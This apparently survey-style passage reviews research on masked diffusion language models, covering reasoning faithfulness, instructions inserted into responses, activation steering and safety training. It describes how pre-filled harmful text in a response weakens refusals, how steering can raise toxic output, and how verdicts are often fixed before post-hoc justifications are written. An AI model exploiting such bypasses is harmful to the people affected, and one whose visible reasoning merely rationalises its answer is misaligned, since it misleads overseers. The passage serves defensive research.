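When the model finds its own answer, the order in which positions are filled gives partial evidence of whether the reasoning influenced that answer. If the sampler fixes the answer at step 10, text that appears at step 40 can't have influenced it. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the answer comes before the reasoning. On MATH500, with 512 positions that could be filled in any order, LLaDA fixed its answer before most of the reasoning in 73.9% of responses. The answer typically came 23% of the way through the process, and the middle reasoning token 50% of the way through. In Dream's responses, only about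 2% of the reasoning came after the answer.

Asking for reasoning can make answer-first responses more common. On 1,069 GSM8K problems, adding "Let's think step by step" raised their share from 15.9% to 24.5%, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.3%. When Yeom and colleagues restricted the sampler to positions near the leftmost mask, accuracy with the same words was 83.2%.

Yeom and colleagues point out that the order doesn't show whether the written steps caused the answer, because it records only when tokens became visible. The network might work through the same steps internally during a single pass, fix the answer, and write the steps down later. The text would then describe the calculation accurately without having caused the answer. Early confidence is even weaker evidence, since an answer can change while it is still masked.

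**Tests on masked diffusion models.** Faithfulness tests usually change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes too. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four that researchers apply to autoregressive models: removing the reasoning, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless tokens. In a masked diffusion model, reading the answer gap while the reasoning is masked is close to removing the reasoning, and inpainting makes it easy to insert mistakes.

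Few direct tests of this kind exist for masked diffusion models. Devasier (2026) ran one on LLaDA-8B in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, using 500 factual claims. Each prompt contained a claim and evidence, and asked for a verdict of true or false with a short justification. The verdict settled within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

Devasier then held the wrong verdict fixed and had LLaDA fill in the justification. In 44% of cases the justification supported the correct verdict, contradicting the fixed one. In 50% it supported the wrong verdict, usually through faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. The other 6% fit neither description. One justification for rejecting a true claim about when Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed gave a different date, although the evidence contained no dates.

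In the reverse test, Devasier fixed these justifications, masked words such as "true" and "refuted" in them, and left only the verdict for LLaDA to fill in. LLaDA got 57.3% of the verdicts right, compared with 97.1% when people wrote the justifications. So visible reasoning influences LLaDA's verdict, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Masking removed most of the useful words from justifications that supported a claim, while those that rejected one kept words like "hoax". LLaDA got 17.2% of the supported claims right, against 73.4% of the refuted ones.

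Together, the two tests suggest that LLaDA would use its justification if it appeared before the verdict, but that in ordinary generation the verdict comes first. Delaying the verdict didn't improve accuracy. When the sampler held back the verdict until a quarter of the justification was visible, accuracy was 86.6%, about the same as without a delay. It fell to 79.2% when half had to be visible and 71.9% when 90% did. LLaDA often had the right verdict early and then changed it as mistakes accumulated in the justification.

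Yeom and colleagues found the opposite in arithmetic. They turned 640 GSM8K problems into questions with four options and gave the answer a single position after 280 positions for reasoning. In one condition, the sampler couldn't fill the answer position until step 140. In another, it held back a reasoning token that would have appeared at about the same time as the answer:

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
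|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying an ordinary token made almost no difference, so the gain came from having more reasoning in place before the answer. LLaDA's gain was small, which suggests it would have given the same answer to most of these questions anyway. Dream also fixed its answer early here, although it usually reasons first in free-form responses, so reserving a position for the answer can itself make a model answer too early.

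The difference between the two studies probably comes from the tasks. Checking a claim against evidence in the prompt takes one judgement, and 48 tokens of justification mostly add chances to go wrong. The answer to an arithmetic problem depends on intermediate results. Devasier leaves open whether the pattern would hold in multi-step mathematics.

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that difficulty matters. They had LLaDA find some numbers in a long text and combine them with a formula, and asked for the answer before the reasoning. With 256 steps, the answer became visible on average at step 10 for X + Y + Z, step 63 for (X + Y) × Z, and step 203 for (X − Y × Z) × W. Filling confident positions first therefore postpones hard answers automatically. This gives the reasoning a chance to contribute but doesn't guarantee that it will help, and LLaDA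 got only one of the hardest problems right in this analysis.

Autoregressive models can also settle on an answer well before they write it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that on some tasks a simple probe can read the final answer from a model's activations before the model has written any reasoning. In either kind of model, then, writing the answer after the reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful. Masked diffusion models make one kind of unfaithfulness easier to detect, because the sampler can record the step at which it fixed each token, but a user who receives only the finished text doesn't have that record.

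## How well models follow text placed in their output

A standard sampler keeps supplied text word for word, but this doesn't guarantee that the text the model writes around it will fit. That text might lead naturally into the supplied text, be unrelated to it or contradict it, and only experiments can show how often each happens.

### Instructions in the middle of a response

Nie, Li and colleagues built a benchmark for this called IIF-Bench (short for in-place instruction following). Each of its 5,037 items has a user's request and a piece of supplied text partway through the response, with a gap on either side. The items come in three kinds:

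- Exact phrases (1,573 items). The response must contain a given sentence or set of key phrases word for word.
- Style (1,628 items). The text after the supplied text must be in one of 12 literary styles, from Gothic dread to nonsense verse.
- Discourse (1,836 items). The text after the supplied text must do one of eight things, such as give a counterexample, draw an analogy or end on a rhetorical question.

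In the style and discourse items, the supplied text is an instruction between tags, such as "name and contest an implicit assumption". A program would have to delete this instruction from the finished response, whereas hints and templates are part of what the reader sees.

GPT-5 scores each response out of 100. Up to 40 points are for carrying out the constraint, 20 to 30 for fitting the context, 20 for smooth transitions at the boundaries, and 10 to 20 for the quality of the response as a whole. The autoregressive models received a description of the constraint and its position in the prompt instead. These are the scores before any special training (MMaDA is a diffusion model that handles both images and text):

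| Model | Exact phrases | Style | Discourse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (autoregressive) | 63.74 | 67.18 | 70.42 | 67.11 |
| Qwen3-8B (autoregressive) | 61.42 | 65.83 | 67.56 | 64.94 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 67.42 | 64.51 | 56.59 | 62.84 |
| LLaDA-8B | 62.18 | 58.91 | 51.38 | 57.49 |
| MMaDA | 60.27 | 56.12 | 50.21 | 55.53 |
| Dream-7B | 59.83 | 56.94 | 48.65 | 55.14 |

The four diffusion models average 57.75, almost ten points below GPT-4o and seven below Qwen3, which is about the same size as they are. Of the four, only LLaDA-1.5 beats GPT-4o on exact phrases. As the constraints become more abstract, the autoregressive models score higher and the diffusion models score lower.

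Human raters gave LLaDA-8B only 20.67 of the 40 points for carrying out phrase constraints. This is surprisingly low, because a phrase fixed in place should automatically earn the 25 points for exact wording. The likely reason is that the phrase is inside a tagged instruction, and the model has to write it out again afterwards. This fits the researchers' description of how they built the items, in which they required the continuation to contain the phrase. If so, IIF-Bench measures how well models obey instructions placed in their output, which is a different skill from writing around a finished sentence.

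### Increasing attention to the supplied text

The low scores could mean that the diffusion models are unable to carry out the instructions, or that the instructions have too little influence on what they write. To find out, Nie, Li and colleagues increased the attention that every position gives to the supplied text, without changing the model's weights:

$$A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{Q_i\cdot K_j}{\sqrt d}+M_{ij}+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[j\in S]\right)$$

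Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. $Q_i$ and $K_j$ are lists of d numbers that the network computes for positions i and j, and their product measures how relevant j is to i. $M_{ij}$ is the model's ordinary attention mask. The last term adds α if j is in S, the set of positions that hold the supplied text, and zero otherwise.

The softmax turns these sums into shares that add up to 1, so adding α multiplies each supplied token's weight by $e^\alpha$ before normalization. If the supplied text would normally get 5% of a position's attention, α = 1 raises that to 12.5% and α = 3 raises it to 51%.

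A moderate α improved both LLaDA's and Dream's scores, while a large α made the text less fluent and less suited to its context. Any extra attention to the supplied text comes at the expense of the prompt and the neighbouring words, which the model needs for grammar and meaning. Nie, Li and colleagues conclude that untrained models can follow the instructions but often give them too little priority. The probe supports low priority as one cause of failure but doesn't show that it is the main one, especially for the discourse items, where writing a good rebuttal also takes general skill.

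### Training models to use supplied text

GRAFT, the researchers' training method, is meant to make this shift of attention permanent. The first of its two stages is ordinary fine-tuning on responses that satisfy their constraints, except that the loss covers only the gaps. If it also covered the supplied text, the model would learn to produce those particular constraints instead of learning to write around them.

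The second stage uses pairs of responses to the same request x with the same constraint c. The preferred response, $y^+$, satisfies the constraint, and the rejected one, $y^-$, is the version from before the researchers' pipeline rewrote it to do so. The loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x,c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x,c)}\right)$$

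where σ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely and the rejected text less likely, relative to the reference model. Again, only the text in the gaps counts.

GRAFT raised the average score of the four diffusion models from 57.75 to 73.10, with little effect on general benchmarks. The first stage, which is plain fine-tuning, raised it to 69.08, about three-quarters of the total gain. GPT-4o still scored highest on the discourse items, less than a point above LLaDA-8B.

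These gains are hard to extrapolate from. The training and test items are separate, but they come from the same benchmark and rewriting pipeline, so the diffusion models were trained on the same kinds of constraint they were tested on. GPT-4o and the other autoregressive models did not have this training. The results show that diffusion models can learn this task, but they do not establish whether an instruction works better inside the response than in the prompt.

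The scoring has weaknesses too. Nearly all the human scores are whole numbers or thirds, which suggests that each is an average of only three ratings. Still, the human scores were close to GPT-5's, and JudgeLM, a second model, ranked the systems much as GPT-5 did.

One sample response also raises doubts about what counts as success. The request was for a poem about love and a reed in the style of John Donne, and the supplied text told the model to continue in a "joyful pastoral" style with sunlight and birdsong. The untrained model's poem opened with twilight and moonlight, then switched to sunlight, birdsong and streams after the instruction. The GRAFT model's poem was sunny throughout. Nie, Li and colleagues present the untrained model's poem as a failure, although the instruction applied only to the continuation and their own scoring rules penalise a style that spreads beyond it.

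**Several instructions at once.** GRAFT trains on one piece of supplied text per response, and the benefit shrinks when there are more. These are LLaDA-8B's scores after training:

| Kind of constraint | One piece of supplied text | Two pieces | Three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrases | 80.23 | 77.86 | 76.04 |
| Style | 75.11 | 70.58 | 66.73 |
| Discourse | 69.64 | 63.91 | 58.42 |
| Overall | 75.03 | 70.78 | 67.06 |

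Dream's scores fell in much the same way. The position of a single instruction mattered far less. For each model, the best and worst placements differed by only about one point. Nie, Li and colleagues leave conflicting instructions for later work.

### Distance and surplus masks

The attention probe concerns how much weight the model gives supplied text. That weight depends partly on the text's distance from the gap and the number of masks still in the row. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) studied both factors in *Masks Can Be Distracting* by placing relevant text at different points in the input.

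In one task, the model had to pick the adjective from "knit", "quirky" and "persuade". The researchers didn't state the rule, so the model had to infer it from ten worked examples mixed with 40 examples of an unrelated number task. Each answer was one token long, so the order in which the model filled in tokens could not affect it.

LLaDA and Dream were most accurate when the ten relevant examples were right next to the masked answer, and did worse as the examples moved farther away. The same happened with the question in the middle or at the start of the input, so accuracy depended on how close the examples were to the mask. Dream did better with relevant text on the left, probably because of its earlier autoregressive training.

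Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the factor 1/t in the training loss causes this preference for nearby text. The factor gives each masked token more weight when few tokens are masked, and the neighbouring words are then usually enough to predict it. They didn't test this explanation, and it may be only partly right, because the total weight is the same at every masking level.

They then added extra masks after the answer position and had the model fill every mask in a single step, scoring only the answer. The extra masks contain no information, yet LLaDA's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for the base model and 27 for the fine-tuned one. Adding dots instead of masks lowered accuracy by only 3 and 10 points, so a long run of identical tokens doesn't fully explain the drop. Dream lost 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks. The harm to LLaDA grew with the number of irrelevant examples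 in the input, which suggests that masks make it harder for the network to pick out the relevant ones.

LLaDA recovered most of the lost accuracy when it filled the masks over 40 steps, especially when it started with the most confident predictions. For inpainting, this is another reason to keep only a few tokens in the first denoising steps, when the sequence has the most masks and a short hint far from a gap is probably easiest to miss. This is an inference, because the relevant text in these experiments was always in the prompt.

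Fine-tuning can also reduce the harm from extra masks. Piskorz and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on pairs of inputs that differed only in the number of added masks, and penalised any difference between its predictions for the two. After about 1,200 training steps, extra masks did much less harm, and the base model made better use of distant examples. Fine-tuning on the same inputs without the penalty didn't have this effect.

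### Filling in the prompt

In principle, inpainting should also work on the prompt. A program could fix the response, mask part of the prompt, and have the model fill in instructions that would lead to that response. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, found that the released versions of LLaDA and Dream do this badly. When they masked 128 positions at the start of a GSM8K prompt, LLaDA filled most of them with end-of-sequence tokens. Dream solved 54.3% of the problems with the filled-in prompt, compared with 79.3% when it received 16 worked examples instead.

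They attribute this to fine-tuning, which masks only the response. The model then always has a complete prompt, and gets no practice at restoring one. They fine-tuned both models with masks on the prompt and response alike, using 95,000 examples in which a model grades a piece of writing. The models then filled in missing parts of a grading prompt, such as the scoring guide, and graded new texts with the result. The table shows how well LLaDA's grades agreed with human ones (1 is perfect agreement on the ranking, and 0 is none) on a set of news summaries, SummEval, and on a more varied set of tasks, BigGen-Bench:

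| Additional fine-tuning | SummEval | BigGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 0.078 |
| Masks on the response only | 0.504 | 0.406 |
| Masks on prompt and response | 0.465 | 0.548 |
| Masks on both, then on the response only | 0.535 | 0.525 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on grading examples of any kind. Masking the prompt as well as the response clearly helped on BigGen-Bench, but on SummEval it did slightly worse than masking only the response, unless a second round of fine-tuning followed. The paper's text gives different figures for the two middle SummEval scores (0.477 and 0.490), which would reverse their order. The evidence that response-only masking is the main obstacle is therefore mixed.

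Some of the prompts LLaDA wrote were odd but effective. In one scoring guide, it replaced descriptions such as "Very poor overall" with the numbers 1.0, 1.2, 1.8, 4.8 and 5.0. This made the model more likely to give decimal grades, which matched the human ratings better. On GSM8K, the original LLaDA solved 76.4% of problems with a prompt written by the retrained version, compared with 73.1% with 16 worked examples. The prompt was less than a tenth as long as the examples.

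iLLaDA's developers also put masks on both prompts and responses during fine-tuning, so iLLaDA may be able to fill in prompts without further training. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi didn't include it.

### Wrong or contradictory text

So far the supplied text has been correct, or at least reasonable. If the text is wrong and stays fixed, the model can only build on the mistake or write something inconsistent with it.

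Researchers have studied the same problem in autoregressive models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that replaces one sentence of a model's reasoning with a mistaken version and has the model continue from there. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that models recovered from such mistakes more often when the mistakes were obvious or when the context gave more evidence for the right answer. With inpainting, a mistake can also affect the text before it.

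A masked diffusion model can either follow text placed in its output or contradict it. When Devasier placed false verdicts in LLaDA's responses and kept them fixed, LLaDA supported the verdict in some of its justifications and contradicted it in others.

In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) ran a larger test with 150 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from more than one article. Each response began with a slot for evidence, followed by positions for reasoning and a single position for an answer from A to D. The program left the evidence slot masked until step 20 of 32, then filled it with the correct facts, a version with the key name or number swapped for a false one, or a message that no evidence was available.

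By step 20 the models had already fixed their answers, so the evidence changed nothing. At step 24, the program therefore turned some positions back into masks. When it reopened both the reasoning and the answer, Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA followed whatever evidence was in the slot:

| Evidence in the response | Right answer | The false answer that the altered evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.7% | 2.4% |
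| False | 8.7% | 90.0% |
| None | 33.6% | |

A model that followed false evidence 90% of the time was using a sensible strategy, because without evidence the models did only slightly better than guessing among four options. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would also follow evidence that it could tell was wrong.

Liao and Li's other task, which used chains of eight arithmetic steps, comes closer to that situation. With the reasoning and answer reopened and the evidence supporting a false answer, LLaDA and Dream chose that answer 57% of the time and the right one 17% of the time. They chose the right answer only 47% of the time even with correct evidence, so the task was hard for them in any case. A cleaner test would use simple problems such as the one about Mia's pencils, with "35 − 9 =" fixed where the model can easily calculate 36. No large-scale test of this kind seems to exist.

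**When two visible texts disagree.** Liao and Li also tried reopening only the answer. The response then began with the correct evidence, followed by the model's earlier reasoning, which it had written without that evidence. Accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 96.7% when the old reasoning was removed, so in many cases the old reasoning influenced the answer more than the correct evidence did. The reasoning was also closer to the answer, so the preference for nearby text may have contributed.

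One experiment tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered by replacing it with reasoning that the same model had written for the same question with the opposite evidence. The replacement moved answers 28.3 percentage points further towards the answer it supported than the same tokens did in shuffled order. Coherent transplanted reasoning can therefore steer the answer even when it contradicts the evidence in the response.

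The result depends on the question format as well as the model. On 100 questions with short written answers instead of multiple choice, reopening the reasoning gave an advantage of 46 points for LLaDA, 63 for iLLaDA and one for Dream, after allowing for the effect of rewriting without evidence.

A program that adds a hint partway through generation should therefore remask any reasoning that the hint might overturn. Remasking only part of it is less reliable. When Liao and Li remasked only the reasoning tokens they ranked as most influential on the answer, the best version reached 70% accuracy, compared with 99% when they remasked all of the reasoning.

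The model may assign a low probability to a wrong token even though the sampler leaves it in place. *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) replaced some visible tokens with wrong ones and found that the network gave the original tokens much higher probabilities than the replacements. *Remask, Don't Replace* uses such probabilities to decide which tokens to remask, and reports better results from masking a doubtful token and predicting it again than from replacing it directly.

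A program could use the same signal to warn a user about a doubtful hint while leaving the hint unchanged. Some of these warnings would be false alarms, because a correct hint can also be surprising, particularly on problems the model can't solve alone.

Two-way attention lets a model use correct text on both sides of a mistake, but it doesn't by itself make the model good at handling errors. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) compares diffusion and autoregressive models under 32 kinds of everyday noise in their input, and concludes that robustness depends on a model's particular weights, not on the diffusion design. Masking parts of the input prompt, tested in five variants, didn't improve performance.

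### Steering through internal activations

Placing text in the output is a poor way to control qualities such as sentiment and formality. Placing the phrase "a wonderful day" in a film review doesn't make the whole review positive, and no single phrase makes a text informal. To control these qualities, a program can instead change the network's activations, the internal values it computes at each layer, and leave every response position for the model to fill.

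Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, do this with a reference text that has the desired quality. At each denoising step, the program masks the reference to the same degree as the unfinished response and runs the network on both. At certain layers, it then moves the activations of the response towards those of the reference:

$$h_x \leftarrow h_x+\alpha\left(\mathcal{A}(h_y)-\mathcal{A}(h_x)\right)$$

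Here $h_x$ and $h_y$ are the activations for the response and the reference, and α sets the strength. The operation $\mathcal{A}$ averages the activations over neighbouring positions, which blurs individual words and keeps what they have in common, such as a cheerful tone. The outputs shared few four-word sequences with the references, so the model wasn't just copying them.

With ILRR at its strongest setting, a classifier rated 100% of LLaDA's 50-token responses positive. The best competing method, which generates several candidates and favours those with high scores, reached 69.4%. ILRR also raised the share of toxic outputs to 71.2%, compared with 9.0%. Twenty harmless reference texts were enough to cut the share of toxic continuations from 40.9% to 8.0% on 791 highly toxic prompts.

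Models follow a reference more often when it is coherent. Avrahami and Nachmani found that 97.3% of outputs had the intended quality when the reference was intact, 61.3% when its words were shuffled, and 37.3% when it was grammatical nonsense. The figure was 46.7% when the reference changed sentiment halfway through. They tested only broad qualities and left reasoning and combinations of several references for later work.

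Another approach looks for the parts of the activations that correspond to a quality. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features. Only a few are active at once, and many match recognisable concepts. *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses such features to steer Dream at every denoising step. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) argue in *Steering Without Breaking* that steering with equal strength at every step is wasteful, because different qualities take shape at different times.

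One study measured when features for topic, sentiment and style became active in several models. In MDLM, a small masked diffusion model with 124 million parameters, the topic features reached half of their growth within the first 2% of generation, while the sentiment features took 23%. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of generation. In Dream, all of the growth came in the last quarter for every quality measured. The study's adaptive method steers most strongly when the relevant features are growing fastest.

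The next table compares steering with a plain instruction in the prompt, averaged over topic, sentiment and style. "Quality" is a classifier's average confidence that the text had the intended quality, in percent, and another language model rated fluency from 1 to 5:

| Method | LLaDA, quality | LLaDA, fluency | Dream, quality | Dream, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.1 | 3.56 | 30.8 | 3.75 |
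| Instruction in the prompt | 63.6 | 3.15 | 54.1 | 3.57 |
| Features, equal strength throughout | 95.0 | 2.56 | 99.5 | 2.05 |
| Features, adaptive strength | 84.8 | 2.97 | 98.8 | 2.21 |

Steering controls these qualities much more firmly than an instruction does, but makes the text less fluent. Zhou and colleagues chose the strength that gave the most control within a limit on quality, so weaker steering should read better. The adaptive method recovers some of the lost fluency, though for LLaDA it also reduces control by about ten points. For Dream, a simpler technique produces more fluent text. It adds the average difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of texts, and gave 95.5% confidence at a fluency of 2.96.

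Steering towards several qualities at once is harder. When Zhou and colleagues steered Dream towards two or three, the adaptive method kept average confidence at 95.8%, but fluency dropped to 1.34.

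## Safety training when others can write into the response

Much of the training that teaches language models to refuse harmful requests comes from work on autoregressive models. These models normally begin a refusal with the first word. Once the model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", the rest of the refusal follows naturally, so training can succeed by changing little more than the opening. Researchers call this shallow alignment, and *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found a version of it in masked diffusion models.

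On 150 harmful prompts, the predictions of the fine-tuned LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 had a high KL divergence from those of LLaDA's base model in the first denoising steps. The divergence then dropped quickly. This pattern held whether the sampler worked from left to right, by confidence or in random order, so the safety training had mostly changed the models' predictions in the early steps.

A masked diffusion model can start anywhere in the response, whereas an autoregressive model always produces the first word first. Text fixed in the response can weaken a masked diffusion model's refusals because the model effectively starts partway through a normal run, when the safety training has less effect. For example, if 40 of a response's 128 positions already hold text, LLaDA effectively starts almost a third of the way through.

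### Ending a harmful response at any position

A2D (short for "any-order, any-step defense") trains the model to predict the end-of-sequence token wherever a harmful response has a mask. The training program masks a random share of each response, as in LLaDA's ordinary training. For every masked position i, the target is

$$y_i^{*}=\begin{cases}\text{end} & \text{if the response is harmful}\\ y_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

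where $y_i$ is the original token. If the program masks three tokens of an eight-token harmful response, the other five stay visible and the model learns to predict "end" at all three gaps. The masked share varies from nearly 0 to 1, so the model practises on harmful texts that are almost empty, almost complete and anything in between.

A model trained only on such examples could learn to predict end tokens everywhere. The data therefore also includes safe answers to ordinary prompts and safe responses to harmful ones. For these examples, the model restores the original words as usual.

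Jeung and colleagues chose the end token because models already produce it often, as padding. When they used an unseen symbol or an ordinary word instead, MMLU scores were 2.7 to 7.9 points lower. The end token may suit iLLaDA less well, since its fine-tuning data had no padding.

A2D trains LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream on 30,000 examples, on top of their existing safety training. Averaged over five kinds of safety test, the share of harmful responses fell from 60.2% to 6.8% for LLaDA, from 58.4% to 9.1% for LLaDA-1.5 and from 40.2% to 2.8% for Dream. Ordinary refusal training lowered the averages only to 51.5%, 49.6% and 36.4%, respectively. With A2D, the rate never exceeded 3.8% in the tests that put text into the response.

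The cost to general ability was small. These are average benchmark scores before and after A2D, in percent:

| Model | General knowledge and common sense | Mathematics and science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 66.6 → 66.2 | 41.4 → 40.6 | 32.6 → 35.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 66.4 → 66.9 | 46.9 → 44.8 | 32.0 → 35.6 |
| Dream | 63.0 → 62.2 | 57.2 → 55.9 | 57.4 → 57.4 |

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The A2D models refused none of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. On 70 long prompts of the same kind, LLaDA answered six fewer after A2D training (47.1%, down from 55.7%), while LLaDA-1.5 answered six more (54.3%, up from 45.7%).

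These tests used ordinary prompts, so they don't show how A2D handles harmless supplied text. A novelist might place a violent scene in the response and want the model to write a missing sentence. If the model treated the scene as harmful, it would fill the gap with end tokens. The scene would still be there, so a program that uses inpainting would need to recognise the end tokens as a refusal and tell the user.

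The end token's probability can also be used to detect harmful requests. If it is above 0.9 at the leftmost masked position in the first step, the program can stop immediately. With this threshold, refusals were six times as fast, and the model refused 1.6% of the XSTest prompts. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times as fast but stopped more harmless requests.

**Recovery Alignment.** Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, also train on responses that already contain harmful text. Their method, Recovery Alignment, rewards the model for turning such a response into a safe one. The model fills in the remaining masks, and a separate reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness. They increase the amount of harmful text during training because starting with the hardest cases makes training unstable.

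Yamabe and Sakuma also ran the same training from fully masked rows to see whether the starting point mattered. In one test with harmful text already in the response, LLaDA gave harmful responses 49.0% of the time after training from fully masked rows and 3.0% after Recovery Alignment. Recovery Alignment gave weaker protection when much more of the response was fixed. They explain that it's then practically impossible to write a safe response that fits the context. A2D may work better in such cases, since an end token doesn't have to fit the words around it.

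LLaDA's average over eleven general benchmarks barely changed after Recovery Alignment, going from 52.2% to 52.6%. Its HumanEval score fell from 22.0% to 17.1%, a drop of about eight problems out of 164.

### Refusing in the middle of the response

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, argue that the middle of the response matters more for safety than the beginning. They found that people who can write only the prompt have little control over the middle, because LLaDA tends to fill positions from left to right. Their method, MOSA (middle-token safety alignment), therefore trains the model to put a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens.

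The training program picks a refusal sentence $s^{+}$, such as "therefore, I cannot answer this question", and a harmful phrase $s^{-}$. The reward is

$$R=\max_k\sum_j\log p_\theta(x_{k+j}=s^{+}_j)-\max_k\sum_j\log p_\theta(x_{k+j}=s^{-}_j)$$

where k runs over the possible starting points in that window. The model gets a high reward if the refusal is likely at any one of them and the harmful phrase is unlikely at all of them. Each refusal sentence ends with an end token, so even if the response starts badly, it should stop early. A penalty for drifting from the original model helps preserve its other abilities.

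Xie and colleagues trained only LLaDA, using 3,000 harmful questions and about 12 minutes on two processors. On one benchmark, the average rate of harmful responses over eight kinds of test fell from 73.3% to 6.8%. When the same training targeted the first tokens instead, the rate was 29.6%. Capability scores again fell only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.3% on GSM8K, 66.4% to 65.9% on MMLU and 32.8% to 30.4% on HumanEval. None of these benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

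All eight tests used only the prompt. Inpainting lets an attacker write into the middle of the response as easily as the beginning, so a central assumption behind MOSA no longer holds. When Yamabe and Sakuma included MOSA in the test described above, LLaDA still gave harmful responses 46.0% of the time.

### Keeping refusals that appear early

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked at where refusal words appear in the response and at which denoising step. In LLaDA and Dream, "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps and near the start of the response.

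They then placed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at a fixed position in the responses of the base models, which have had no safety training. At the start of the response, it cut LLaDA's rate of harmful responses from 86.3% to 7.7%. Three-quarters of the way through, it cut the rate to 41.9%. Dream's rate fell from 66.5% to 10.9% with the sentence at the start and to 60.4% with it three-quarters of the way through. A refusal visible from the first step therefore reduces harmful responses in any position, but most at the beginning.

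Models often come close to refusing even when they end up complying. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, a refusal word was at some step the top prediction for a position near the start, but the sampler kept a refusal word in only 4.1% of them. These predictions lasted an average of 7.4 steps in unsafe responses and 21.3 in safe ones.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a sampling rule called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), which needs no training. For each masked position near the start, the program adds up the probabilities of a set of refusal words, $m_{\text{ref}}$, and of words that signal compliance, $m_{\text{comp}}$, such as "sure". It keeps the most likely refusal word if

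$$m_{\text{ref}}\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad m_{\text{ref}}\ge m_{\text{comp}}+\delta$$

for three steps in a row, and if a refusal word is also among the model's top predictions. The threshold τ is only about 0.006 for LLaDA and 0.002 for Dream.

Across six sets of harmful prompts, RAEC reduced LLaDA's average rate of harmful responses from 14.7% to 11.9%, and Dream's from 8.2% to 3.7%. Scores on GSM8K and a news classification task fell by half a point at most. RAEC may still make ordinary answers worse in ways these tests don't measure, because Dream's list of refusal words includes common words such as "really", "information" and "Important". Wang and colleagues removed words that were also common in harmless responses, but they checked only responses to programming tasks.

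### Where safety is decided

The three methods rest on different assumptions:

| Method | Where safety is decided | What the method changes | Trains on responses that already contain harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | At every masked position and every step | The model's weights | Yes |
| MOSA | Mainly in the middle of the response | The model's weights | No |
| RAEC | In the earliest steps, especially near the start | The sampler | No training |

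Jeung et al. and Wang et al. agree that current safety training works mainly in the first steps of generation. A2D extends this training to later steps, while RAEC makes better use of the early ones. A2D's approach is safer when others supply part of the response, because generation may then effectively begin partway through.

Xie and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues about how a phrase's position in the response changes its effect. Xie and colleagues tested one set of phrases at the beginning and another in the middle, so the wording may explain part of their result. Wang and colleagues moved the same sentence from place to place, which makes their comparison cleaner. MOSA could still work well even if the middle isn't decisive, because LLaDA already tends to refuse at the start and a second refusal further on gives it another chance to stop.

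The safety figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the papers use different judges and settings. On one test that both groups ran, Wang and colleagues' rate for unprotected LLaDA was less than a tenth of Jeung and colleagues'.

### Checks during and after generation

Other defences leave the model's weights unchanged and correct the response during sampling. *DiffuGuard* (Li et al., 2026) adds randomness to the choice of early tokens, then checks finished blocks and repairs unsafe ones. Li et al. report that harmful responses fell from 47.9% to 14.7% across four models. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, found DiffuGuard much less consistent. In their tests, it lowered LLaDA's average from 46% to 38% but raised Dream's from 20% to 41%.

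Their own method steers the network's activations towards refusal, more strongly when the response looks risky. After the first block, a small classifier checks the text. If it finds a problem, the program masks the block and most of the prompt, and the model writes them again. This lowered LLaDA's average to 24% and Dream's to 18%.

Remasking conflicts with inpainting because a safety method may need to remove text that the sampler has to protect. A reasonable rule would be to discard the whole response when a check fails, instead of trying to repair the gaps around text that can't change.

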